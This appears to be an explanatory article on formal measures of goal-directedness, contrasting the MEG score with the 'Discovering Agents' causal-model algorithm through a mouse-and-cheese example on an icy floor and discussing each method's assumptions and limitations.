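The paper's example is a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right behaves the same way at first, and both score 0.69 for cheese on MEG. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives both mice many trials to learn this, the mouse that wants cheese switches to the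 left, while the one with the habit keeps going right.

The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means. A mouse that wants cheese adapts to a change in the ice, because the ice affects where it ends up. If the experimenter starts handing out cheese regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to getting cheese. *Discovering Agents* turns these tests into algorithms that label the decisions and utilities in a causal model, and proves that the labels are correct under certain assumptions.

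The method requires the model to have a *mechanism variable* for every ordinary variable, representing the rule that determines it, such as the probability of slipping. The experimenter must be able to change these rules freely and let the system adapt to each change. The system must respond optimally every time and always break ties in the same way. Real animals and most AI systems don't meet this standard. With weaker assumptions, the method can still find decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

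The answer also depends on how much of the system's history the observer includes. By this definition, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it stays fixed after training, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. This may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility for the behaviour, but it is inconvenient for anyone assessing a finished system.

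In the MEG paper, MacDermott and colleagues criticise *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott and Everitt had earlier helped to write, mainly for leaving undefined what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. If the observer labels the cheese's position as a mechanism, the mouse counts as adapting to a change in how its world works, and the *Discovering Agents* algorithm finds an agent. If she labels it as an ordinary variable, the mouse counts as only following a fixed rule, and the algorithm finds none. The causal structure and the MEG score are the same in both cases.

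They also object that the algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer when goal-directedness seems to be a matter of degree, that it requires the model to contain the system's utility already, and that it is a theoretical procedure researchers can't readily run. They concede that their own measure's results may not hold in new circumstances, a problem that interventions help with.

An observer can combine the two ideas by calculating a single MEG score over the original and altered worlds, as long as the mouse can tell which one it is in. On the icy floor, the mouse with the habit gets cheese on 70% of trials before the cheese moves and 30% afterwards. Its average is 50%, the same as flipping a coin, so its score falls from 0.69 to 0. The mouse that adapts gets cheese on 70% of trials in both worlds, the best possible rate, and its score stays at 0.69.

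The result still depends on which changes she tries. If a lamp always hangs above the cheese and she moves the two together, a mouse that follows the lamp adapts perfectly and keeps its full score for cheese. If she hangs the lamp on the wrong side in half the trials, the mouse's score for cheese drops to zero, while its score for the lamp stays at 0.69.
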